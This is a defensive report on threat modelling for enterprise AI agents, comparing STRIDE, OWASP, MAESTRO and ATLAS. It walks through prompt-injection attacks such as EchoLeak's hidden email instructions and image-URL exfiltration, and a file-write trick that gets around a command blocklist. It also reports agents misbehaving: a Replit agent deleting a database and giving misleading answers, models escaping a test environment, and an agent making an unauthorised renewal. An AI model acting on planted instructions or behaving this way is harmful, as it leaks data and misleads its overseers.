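# Threat modelling for enterprise AI agents: tool chains, browser use and agent-to-agent protocols

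## Agents, tools and threat models: the basics

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions over several steps. While a chatbot only produces text, an agent can also search a company's files, run a program, send an email or pay an invoice. It does this through tools, which are functions the model can call to read data or change something outside itself. Companies now connect agents to internal systems and let them browse the web using an employee's logins and pass work to other agents.

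Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could cause harm. A threat model is the resulting structured account of what the system can affect, who or what could cause harm through it, by which paths, and what limits the harm. Security teams already do this for ordinary software, and much of the method carries over to agents. Some parts need rethinking because of how agents run.

### One task, step by step

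Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its documentation. A developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests for one source file. The software around the model sends it this request, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call to run the tests. The software runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then calls tools to read the source file and the test file. Next, it calls tools to make an edit and rerun the tests, which now all pass. Finally, the model produces a short text report for the developer with no tool call, so the loop ends.

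Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. The model picked each call after seeing the result of the one before.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle at a lower level for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After each tool call, Codex appends the call and its output to the previous prompt and sends the model the whole prompt again, so the prompt keeps growing. A web page that a tool fetched in step two is still in the prompt at step twenty. Each item in the initial prompt has a role label, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant.

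A model can handle only a limited amount of text in one call (its context window). When the growing prompt nears this limit, the software replaces the older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, so a safety rule that appears only in the opening message can be lost during a long task. It advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the software sends again with every request.

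### The harness

The software that does all this sending, appending and executing is called the harness. It connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and the environment where actions run. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, warns that a harness does not by itself provide isolation. A harness carries out the model's requests with whatever access its own process has, so if it runs on an employee's laptop and nothing else confines it, a tool call can reach whatever the employee's account can reach.

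A sandbox confines a program by enforcing limits on the files, network addresses and processes it can access. It may cover less than a buyer assumes. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the built-in tool that runs shell commands. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

Vendors disagree on what "harness" covers. Anthropic counts the execution environment as part of it, while OpenAI treats that environment as something the harness connects to. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, found no settled definition and proposed eight components, listing sandboxing and permissions separately because one can fail without the other. A properly sandboxed agent can still delete everything in its own workspace if the permission rules allow it, and an approval rule can't stop a process that has already escaped its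 sandbox. A security team therefore can't do much with the claim "our harness is secure" until the vendor says which components it means.

The harness also affects how the model behaves. Gertler and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation of how readily its models compromise infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the measured tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran under a production harness and system prompt instead of a research set-up. OpenAI developed the evaluation after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. The figure applies only to that evaluation, but it is a good reason to distrust any model's safety score if the harness isn't reported.

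### Instructions hidden in data

Every tool result enters the same prompt as the user's request. The agent needs this to do its work, but attackers can exploit it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for an attack in which someone plants instructions in content the model will later read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, but in this attack they never interact with the AI system directly. The paper showed that Bing's chat sidebar could pick up instructions from a web page even when they were invisible to the person viewing it.

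*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden text as an instruction.

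The post's title refers to SQL injection, an older attack that looks similar, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the site's database runs them. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database as data that is never executed. Language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's sentence are all the same kind of text.

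Role labels do less to solve this problem than they appear to. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the source of a passage more from how it sounds than from its label.

David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI is more hopeful about models in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), and reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But it also compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company caps the refunds. Both David C and OpenAI recommend limiting what a deceived agent can do.

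OpenAI also borrows two terms from conventional security analysis. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An agent that can read an inbox and send data out gives an attacker both. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a real case, EchoLeak, in which one email caused Microsoft Copilot to leak files.

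### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The operating system let Tymshare's compiler, a program that customers ran on their own code, write to files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to overwrite that file, although the customer did not, and the billing information was lost.

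The compiler's code for producing output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became dangerous once the compiler had authority from both the customer and the system but could not specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

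An agent is in the same position as the compiler whenever it has more access than the people whose text it reads. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and through it uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity carried out every action.

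Hardy could fix the compiler because a program can keep two authorities apart once it has a way to name them. A model can't do this if it can't reliably tell whose instruction it is following, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The post relays a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Taken literally, the rule would stop an assistant from updating a customer record after reading a stranger's email, which is the sort of work companies want assistants to do. The rule is probably more useful for spotting risky combinations than as a policy.

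### Threat modelling for ordinary software

*Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software-security references, reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, explains the method Microsoft developed through the example of an invented company that collects accounting files from its sales staff and turns them into weekly reports.

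The team first identifies the assets, which include the sales figures and the list of sales staff, and the actors, who include the sales staff, other insiders and competitors. It then draws a data-flow diagram with symbols for processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), interactors (people and outside systems) and the data flows between them. A dotted line marks each trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts of the system that the team trusts to different degrees.

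Drawing the diagram already turns up problems. The first version showed data going into the analysis database but nobody reading it, which revealed that the team had forgotten a whole group of users. It also showed the salesperson's computer in detail, as if the company controlled it. The revised diagram treats that computer as an outside party, because an attacker doesn't have to use the company's software.

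The team then checks each element against six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Microsoft defines the categories in the documentation for its threat-modelling tool, and each has an example in the sales system.

| Category | Property at risk | Example in the sales system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A fake collection server receives the files that staff submit |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone adds a false entry to the list of sales systems and submits invented figures |
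| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A salesperson overwrites earlier figures and denies it, and no record proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A competitor reads the staff list as it crosses the network |
| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker makes the collection server unreachable on the last day of the quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An outsider gets the collection process to run the outsider's own code |

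The team checks processes for all six STRIDE threats, data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors for spoofing and repudiation.

Hernan and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the method. A team can protect every component against a threat and still be unable to show that the components resist it together. Threats often appear only when systems are combined, because this violates an assumption that one of them relied on.

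### What an agent changes

An agent's components are connected during the task. In the sales system, programmers decided in advance which process reads which file, so the arrows on the diagram are fixed. Bad input can corrupt a figure, but it can't create a new arrow unless the code has a flaw. In an agent, as OWASP puts it, the model decides the control flow. An agent that can use any of ten tools after any other has ninety possible two-step sequences, and the text it reads influences which one it takes.

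An agent can cause harm with no attacker present. OpenAI's enterprise guide describes an agent that processes approved invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop, because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal helps with the invoices and try to pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, every individual check passes and the company has a contract that nobody authorised. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a similar example, in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. The threat model therefore has to include the agent itself as an actor.

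OWASP says STRIDE needs extending for AI, while OpenAI recommends using it where appropriate. These positions are close, because STRIDE's categories still apply to agents. A leaked file is information disclosure whether the cause was a stolen password or a sentence in an email. But the standard diagram has no way to show that ordinary text arriving through a legitimate channel can change what a process does, and several groups have written frameworks for agents to fill that gap.

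The trust boundary also becomes harder to place. Trusted instructions and untrusted data sit together in the model's context, where a team can't reliably separate them, but the team can place a boundary between the model's request and the system that would carry it out. OpenAI advises tracing the path from low-trust text to a consequential action (one that is costly, regulated or hard to undo), then finding the independent boundary on that path. An independent boundary is a limit enforced outside the model, so it holds even if the model is mistaken or manipulated. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with such controls in place.

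OpenAI illustrates this with a coding agent that finds instructions in a repository to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent might well try, but if the repository's rules block both changes and the agent lacks permission to merge code, the attempt wastes some time without affecting production.

In real deployments, these paths often run through third-party software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools on separate programs called MCP servers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that MCP spares developers from building a custom connection for each tool. A browser agent reads and operates web pages, often inside the user's own logged-in browser, so it can read text written by a stranger and have an employee's access in the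 same session. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent find another, give it a task and receive the result, which then enters the first agent's context as more text.

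## The published frameworks for modelling agent threats

The frameworks written for agents serve different purposes. OWASP publishes lists of threats to check a system against. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes cloud security guidance, provides a way to divide an agent system into layers. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues what attackers do. Other publications describe how to run the analysis, and they differ on whether to begin with the system's parts or with an attack.

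### OWASP's taxonomy

OWASP published its taxonomy of agent threats in February 2025 and revised it that December. The revised version has seventeen threats, T1 to T17. A team starts from a description of its agent and answers six questions to find out which threats apply:

1. Does the agent decide its own steps? Then the team considers goal manipulation, misaligned or deceptive behaviour, and actions that nobody can trace afterwards.
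2. Does it rely on stored memory? This brings in memory poisoning and false information that builds on itself.
3. Does it act through tools or outside systems? Six threats follow, including tool misuse, excess privileges, malicious code and compromised suppliers.
4. Does it rely on authentication? Then someone may impersonate a user or an agent.
5. Does it need people to work with it? Attackers may flood reviewers with requests or use the agent to mislead them.
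6. Do several agents interact? Then the team looks at poisoned messages, rogue agents and abuse of the trust between agents.

The second and sixth questions do not apply to a single agent with no stored memory, which leaves twelve threats. Each threat comes with short attack scenarios, and five playbooks set out measures for prevention, detection and response.

OWASP deliberately follows no formal method here because it thinks methods can put off newcomers. It covers only threats particular to agents and refers readers to its other lists for ordinary application flaws and weaknesses in document retrieval. A team that works through only the seventeen threats will therefore leave out a good deal.

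### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP's Top 10, published in December 2025, is a shorter list of priorities. The descriptions below follow *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by one of the project's leaders.

| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text from an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
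| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or borrows more authority than it should have |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt, model or outside agent that the system loads is malicious or altered |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or a document store steers later tasks |
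| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounded sure |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts against its purpose |

In the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario name a real incident or demonstrated exploit for six of the ten entries. Their example for ASI01 is EchoLeak, an email that made Microsoft Copilot leak files. They name none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, a group that includes the two entries most specific to multi-agent systems, ASI07 and ASI08. Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate these four with invented examples, such as a false alarm that leads a chain of defence agents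 to shut down a healthy network.

OWASP applies its numbered labels inconsistently. It released the revised taxonomy alongside the Top 10, but the two classify the same incidents differently. For example, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. The taxonomy lists this under supply-chain attacks, while the Top 10 announcement lists it under rogue agents. An attacker's destructive prompt in Amazon's Q coding agent is a supply-chain attack in the taxonomy and tool misuse in the announcement. A label helps a team look up mitigations, but the number of labels a review produces is a poor measure of how many problems the system has.

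OWASP's agent taxonomy (OWASP, 2025), published on 9 December 2025 and labelled "for 2026", was still the current edition on its site in late November 2026. OWASP also used it to sort the incidents in its roundup for July to September 2026. That roundup refers to a 2026 edition of OWASP's separate Top 10 for language-model applications, but the agent taxonomy still cites the 2025 entries, so teams should check those cross-references. In November 2026, OWASP listed a second version of its guide to securing agentic applications.

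### MAESTRO

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog, introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). Huang reviewed six existing methods, including STRIDE, and argued that they give too little guidance on attacks against machine learning, unpredictable behaviour and interactions between agents. A team using MAESTRO divides its system into seven layers, works through a list of threats for each layer, and ranks the threats it finds by likelihood and impact. It then identifies mitigations for each layer.

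A worked example in Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), from a security consultancy, applies the layers to an agent that books business flights:

| Layer | Threat to the booking agent |
|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | An airline's reply contains text telling the agent to skip approval |
| 6. Security and compliance | The agent has too much access and changes approval records |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | A price query to a vendor includes confidential travel data |
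| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An attacker takes over the agent's cloud machine and buys flights with its keys |
| 3. Agent frameworks | A compromised software library lets an attacker run code on the server |
| 2. Data operations | Text planted in a policy file makes the wrong vendor look approved |
| 1. Foundation models | Requests overwhelm the computing capacity behind the model |

Layer 6 cuts across the others, since every part of the system needs security controls.

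The best argument for working by layer is that it makes a team examine parts of the system where nobody had imagined an attack. For example, few people would begin a workshop with the monitoring logs, where Huang lists six threats, including logs that expose sensitive data and false data that hides an incident. Layers also tend to match how companies divide responsibility, so each finding is likely to have an owner.

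One drawback is the framework's length, as its seven lists hold about fifty threats. Several of these, such as poisoned training data, concern whoever trained the model, and a company that rents a model can do little about them except ask its supplier. In the podcast episode *Decoding Mastro*, threat-modelling practitioners Tarandach, Coles and Romeo discussed whether the framework is too complex for developers. It can also be unclear which layer a threat belongs in. Bishop Fox puts an agent's excessive access to approval data in layer 6 in one example and in layer 4 in the next.

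OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the taxonomy to multi-agent systems, using MAESTRO's layers to describe the architecture. *Overview*, the introduction to a community playbook based on that guide, describes MAESTRO as a complement to the taxonomy, not a replacement. A team can use the layers to decide where to look for threats and the taxonomy's T-numbers to label the ones it finds.

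The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which went out for open peer review in June, expands the framework's seven layers to ten, grouped into three domains. Some layers cut across the others and cover governance, safety, monitoring and identity. A team that starts now should record which version it used, because "layer 4" may not refer to the same layer in both.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, following the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional networks. Its columns are tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. Under each tactic are techniques for achieving it, such as indirect prompt injection. Case studies describe how attackers and researchers have combined techniques in real attacks and demonstrations.

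A team can use ATLAS to describe an attack it has suffered or fears as a sequence of named techniques. Staff who write detection rules or plan test attacks can then use the same names as their counterparts elsewhere. Of the frameworks covered here, ATLAS is the most useful to incident responders.

But ATLAS holds no information about a company's own system, so it can't show which techniques would work there. It also describes adversaries, so it has no natural place for OpenAI's invoice agent, which tries to renew a subscription with no attacker involved. OWASP covers that case under T7, harmful strategies an agent develops without malicious input.

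### Starting from a scenario

Schneider (2026), a security consultant, argues in *Threat modeling agentic AI* that any component-by-component review will miss the attacks that matter most. Schneider's example is a STRIDE review of an email-reading assistant. Every component passes because the mailbox requires a login, the retrieval system filters what it reads, only authorised staff can change the model's instructions, and the tool connections have an approved list and permission checks. The EchoLeak attack would still succeed, because each of its steps is something the system is supposed to do.

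Schneider's alternative has eight steps. The team maps its system onto five zones: inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and communication between agents. It lists every channel through which an attacker could introduce content, then traces a concrete scenario from each channel through the zones, asking what could go wrong at each point and what happens if a control fails.

The worst stories become attack trees, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that lead to it below. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all happen. Schneider keeps the goal specific by writing it as a sentence with a persona, an aim and a consequence. For example, a compromised coordinating agent reroutes approvals so that fraudulent payments look legitimate. In Schneider's view, a worry that nobody can attach a persona to is usually not a threat.

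The team next tags each step with its Top 10 entry, looks up controls, and tries to defeat them on paper. It also checks whether any session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Finally, it uses MAESTRO as a checklist to find parts of the system that no story covered.

The resulting tree is more useful than a list of threats for deciding what to build, because it shows which single control would break the attack and which steps have only one control protecting them. However, a workshop only follows the stories its members think of. Schneider partly acknowledges this limitation by ending with a checklist.

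### OpenAI's case for keeping the established frameworks

OpenAI's August 2026 guide is more conservative. It keeps STRIDE, ATLAS and ATT&CK but changes how the agent appears in them. It recommends treating the agent both as a service that calls a model, as most diagrams would show it, and as an actor within the enterprise, alongside the staff, with its own identity and authority.

This changes what the team looks for. A security team considers what a payroll clerk could do if someone deceived them or they misread their job, but it doesn't worry about the motives of a payroll program. Schneider and Bishop Fox reach the same conclusion from other starting points. Schneider models every agent twice, once as going rogue and once as hijacked, and finds that teams tend to forget the second.

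The guide also has a table of eight attack and failure classes. OpenAI calls them illustrative and not a formal mapping. Each comes with a condition to test:

- **Prompt injection:** untrusted content can't authorise a sensitive action.
- **Tool misuse and excessive agency:** chains of actions stay within the task.
- **Identity and delegation abuse:** login, scope, delegation and revocation all work as intended.
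- **Supply-chain compromise:** new capabilities and updates get a review.
- **Context and memory poisoning:** stored content can't silently redirect a sensitive action.
- **Sensitive-data disclosure:** limits on data access and outgoing actions hold.
- **Runaway or cascading execution:** enforceable limits apply to execution and delegation.
- **Control and audit tampering:** safeguards keep working, and the team can trace who did what.

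Most of these have a counterpart in OWASP's Top 10, but data disclosure does not, because OWASP treats a leak as the outcome of other entries. OpenAI's table has no separate class for unsafe code, messages between agents, or people who trust the agent too much. It is better suited to testing than OWASP's list because a team can check whether each condition holds.

OpenAI and Schneider disagree about where to begin. OpenAI finds it easier to model discrete components first (the credentials, the environment the agent runs in, the gateways that enforce policy, and the tools) and the wider system afterwards. Schneider argues that the component view leads teams to approve systems that leak. They disagree less on attack paths, which OpenAI also advises tracing. Starting with components takes less work, because most security teams already know STRIDE and have diagrams to amend, but a busy team may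 finish the components and never trace the paths.

### One poisoned document in each framework

Suppose a company's assistant answers employees' questions by searching a shared document store. It can also read their mailboxes and send email. An outsider gets a document containing hidden instructions into the store. Weeks later, an employee asks a question that retrieves the document, the model follows the instructions, and the assistant emails confidential files to an outside address.

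**STRIDE** identifies the threats at both ends of this attack path. Under tampering, the team considers who can change the document store, and under information disclosure it considers what could leave by email. Both findings are sound and may lead to tighter rules on uploads and recipients, but the analysis misses the link between them. If outsiders are allowed to submit documents and the assistant is allowed to send email, neither element breaks a rule. Schneider proposes applying STRIDE to the whole attack path, which makes the problem visible, but the team has to find the path first.

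**MAESTRO** shows more places to intervene. The planted text belongs to layer 2, data operations. Schneider's analysis of a similar case adds layer 3, where the agent framework passes retrieved text to the model, and layer 5, where the team should record which documents each answer drew on. Without that record, investigators might never learn which file caused the leak. The layers don't show the order of events, so a team could fill in all seven and still not notice that a question about holiday policy can end with files leaving the company. The agent's changed goal could also fit in either of two layers, since Huang lists goal manipulation in layer 7 while Schneider puts hidden instructions in layer 3.

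The **OWASP Top 10** quickly gives the team names and mitigations. The hidden text is ASI01, its presence in the document store is ASI06, and the email is ASI02. The list doesn't show whether the team's own assistant can send data out, which determines whether the attack is an embarrassment or a breach. Someone reading the finished report might also mistake the three entries for three separate problems.

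An attack tree for the leak has five necessary conditions: the document enters the store, the search retrieves it, the model follows the text, the assistant can read confidential files, and it can send them outside. Reliably blocking any one of them stops this attack. The third depends on the model's judgement, which the team can't count on, while the last two are ordinary permissions.

### Gaps in OWASP's multi-agent guide

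In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared OWASP's guide with seventeen classes of threat drawn from research on multi-agent systems. They judged that the guide missed ten and partly covered the other seven.

Many of the ten involve agents failing together without an attacker. A planning agent passes on a vague subtask, and the agent that receives it tries invalid actions. A checking agent inherits permissions meant for another role and starts carrying out tasks itself. A planner overrides the checker's objections. Others involve an attacker, who might split a forbidden job between a well-protected model and a weaker one so that neither produces anything a monitor would flag.

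One class of threats involves the defences themselves. Some security filters rewrite or trim messages between agents to remove hidden instructions. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a filter that drops a detail from a database query, causing the database to return wrong or sensitive data. A team that adds such a filter should put it on the diagram as a component that can fail.

The count of ten deserves some caution because it openly includes threats that could happen as well as those that have. Several classes, such as agents that optimise for a score instead of the task, are arguably quality problems that become security problems only when the agent has enough access. OWASP's coverage has also expanded since. Its December 2025 taxonomy describes escalation through inherited permissions, and the Top 10 covers agents that collude, but neither includes the harmful filter.

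### From the Top 10 to an audit

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published in May, is a crosswalk that connects the possible failures listed in a threat model to the controls an auditor needs evidence of. AIUC-1 itself is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to Schneider, it has about fifty requirements, and an outside auditor issues a certificate valid for one year, with quarterly retests.

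A team with an ASI01 finding can use the crosswalk to look up the requirements that bear on goal hijacking, and a company preparing for certification can use it to see which threats each requirement addresses. A match is primary if the requirement deals with the core of the risk, and secondary otherwise. Two requirements, one on preventing unauthorised actions and one on restricting unsafe tool calls, are primary for six of the ten entries, so a weak implementation of either undermines much of the mapping.

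A company can meet a matching requirement and still face the risk, because the crosswalk "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", in OWASP's words. In the poisoned document example, a requirement on input filtering covers scanning uploads for hidden instructions. But no requirement specifically covers labelling each retrieved passage with its source, which Schneider also recommends, so a company could pass its audit without doing it.

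OWASP flagged eight such gaps. AIUC-1 changes every quarter, and Schneider checked the gaps against the July 2026 release. "Core" items apply by default, and "optional" ones are part of an audit only if the company includes them.

| Gap flagged in May 2026 | In the July 2026 release | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Communication between agents | Mutual authentication (core), signed messages (optional) | Protection against replayed messages |
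| Agent identity and containment | Verifiable identity for each agent (optional) | Kill switches, containment at runtime |
| Supply-chain attestation | Code signing, checks for altered tool definitions (optional) | Signed tool manifests, version control for prompts |
| Cascading failures | Rate limits and transaction caps (core) | Isolation between planning and executing agents |
| Tool infrastructure | Approved MCP servers, a log of every tool call (core) | Checks that tools do what they advertise |
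| Monitoring inside the runtime | Monitoring of actions (core), sandboxing (optional) | None named |
| Resource and cost abuse | Quotas for each tool (core) | Alerts on abnormal spending |
| Input and output formats | Output validation (core), format checks on MCP tools (optional) | Fixed formats between agent and model |

The missing items cluster where one part of the system hands over to another, which is also where Schneider's attack paths run. Schneider therefore keeps the attack tree as the main record and derives the audit evidence from it. A company that treats the audit evidence as the main record may later drop a control because no requirement mentions it, even if that control was the only thing blocking an attack.

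### Whether any framework finds more threats

The evidence in these works is mostly argument and worked examples. In *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), Zambare, Thanikella and Liu applied MAESTRO to a prototype network-monitoring agent. This shows that people can use the framework on a working system, but one prototype can't show that it finds more threats than another method would. To support attack trees, Schneider cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues, which tested whether practitioners understand and accept the notation, not how many threats they find with it.

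Bishop Fox comes closest to a comparison, since it uses both STRIDE and MAESTRO on the booking agent. But it applies STRIDE to a simple version that only looks things up in an internal database, and MAESTRO to a later version with outside vendors and an approval process. The MAESTRO analysis finds more threats, but almost any method would have found more in the later version because more can go wrong in it. Bishop Fox recommends using both frameworks.

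A fair test would give separate teams the same system, with attack paths known in advance, and count how many each team found. None of these works includes such a test. A team choosing between the frameworks has better reason to decide by cost and by what its staff already know than by claims of wider coverage.

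## Mapping attack paths through chained tools

A team still has to find the attack paths in its own system, whichever framework it uses. An attack path is a sequence of steps from an input an attacker can influence to a harmful effect. In an agent, most of those steps are tool calls, so a team that reviews and approves tools one at a time can miss the path.

### Why acceptable tools combine badly

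In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) give an example from their work at Microsoft. One tool reads files and another sends web requests, and each passes its own security check. An agent with both can read an internal document and post it to an outside server.

Combining tools can break a rule even when the data stays inside the company. In their second example, a database tool handles confidential records, while a planning tool has only the weaker access controls meant for internal material. If the agent passes the records to the planning tool, they no longer have the protection they require.

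An attacker can sometimes use one tool to get around another's safeguard. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with a tool that writes files and a tool that runs commands, except those on a list of dangerous commands. The safeguard checks the command but not the contents of a file that the command runs, so an attacker can write a dangerous command to a file and then run the file.

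Ordinary code scanners have trouble finding these chains because neither tool's code calls the other. The model or the user connects them during the task, through a file or the conversation. Zha and colleagues built a scanner that infers these connections and ran it on 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. It reported 27,123 possible flaws, 31% of which involved a chain of tools. In a sample from 100 servers, analysts reproduced 19 of 20 chain reports and 105 of 130 single-tool reports. When they ran the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains without the earlier steps, the harmful effect never occurred.

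The 31% is a share of the scanner's reports, so it doesn't show how many servers have a dangerous chain. The scanner also checked only for chains within a single server. A company's agent often connects to several servers, and only the company is in a position to review that combination.

*ChainFuzzer* (2026) tested 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. According to Schneider and colleagues, 302 of the 365 vulnerabilities it confirmed (83%) needed more than one tool. The gap between 31% and 83% probably reflects differences between the scanners more than differences in the software, since ChainFuzzer was designed to look for chains. Either figure suggests that approving tools one at a time is inadequate.

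Even checking every pair of tools can miss a conflict among three. Suppose one tool may run in network zone A or B, a second in B or C, and a third in A or C. Every pair has a zone in common, but no zone allows all three. Schneider and colleagues use this case to argue for checking the whole set of tools in a session.

### Labelling each tool by role

A team can make the search manageable by labelling each tool according to whether it (1) brings in text that an outsider could have written, (2) reads sensitive data, or (3) acts on something outside the agent or sends anything out. A tool can have more than one label.

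Here is how the labels might look for an invented customer-service agent with nine tools:

| Role | Tools |
|---|---|
| Admits outside text | Incoming email, attachments, web contact form, public product forum |
| Reads sensitive data | Customer record, billing history, internal case notes |
| Acts or sends outside | Email reply, post to the customer portal |

An attacker who wants to steal data needs one tool from each row, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations to examine. If the company adds a text-message tool, the number rises to 4 × 3 × 3 = 36, a 50% increase that a reviewer would miss by looking at the new tool alone.

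These are combinations to examine, and many will turn out to be harmless. Permissions may make some impossible. But the team shouldn't rule one out just because the agent always reads the customer record before it opens the email. The record stays in the prompt, so instructions in the email can still direct the agent to use it.

All 24 combinations end at one of two sending tools, which also makes the work lighter, because a firm limit on recipients at those two tools affects every combination. *ChainFuzzer* also starts from the end of the chain. It identifies the tools that can do serious damage, then traces backwards to the tools that could feed them. It also uses a model to discard chains that no realistic task would produce. A security team should be more cautious about discarding chains this way, since an attacker's instructions may lead the agent through a sequence that no employee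 would ask for.

The team should also look at the 4 × 2 = 8 paths that skip the middle row, in which outside text can lead directly to an outside action, such as posting a false notice on the customer portal.

The third role is the easiest to mislabel. Every request from a web-fetching tool reveals to the receiving server which address the agent wanted, even though the tool appears only to read. Anthropic restricted Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already fetched. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison recounts how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links, so that Claude's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the website. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

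In another case from the same collection, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images hosted elsewhere, so opening one could send data to an outsider, even though emailing the user seems like an internal action.

Labels also go out of date when someone changes a tool. To handle this, engineers at the payments company Stripe annotate each tool, and automated checks enforce the company's rules when the code changes, according to Bullen's *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta*.

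### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw mentioned earlier, has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the chain from the disclosure by its discoverers, Aim Labs. In outline:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's filter for such instructions doesn't catch it.
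2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material that the employee is allowed to see.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts internal data into the address of an image in its answer. A second filter, which removes outside links, misses this one because of how it is written.
4. The employee's app tries to load the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service will fetch outside addresses on request, and the data reaches the attacker through it.

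The employee doesn't have to click anything. The email also includes an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer gives no hint of where the instructions came from.

Two of the three labels are easy to assign. The mailbox admits outside text, and the internal files are sensitive. The third is harder because Copilot couldn't send email on its own. Data left through the app that displayed the answer, so a team that labelled only Copilot's tools would have found no sender. The map should therefore include the app that displays an agent's output if that app loads anything from outside.

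Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft began working on a fix in the spring and applied it to its own servers in May, so customers did not need to do anything. The public advisory followed on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

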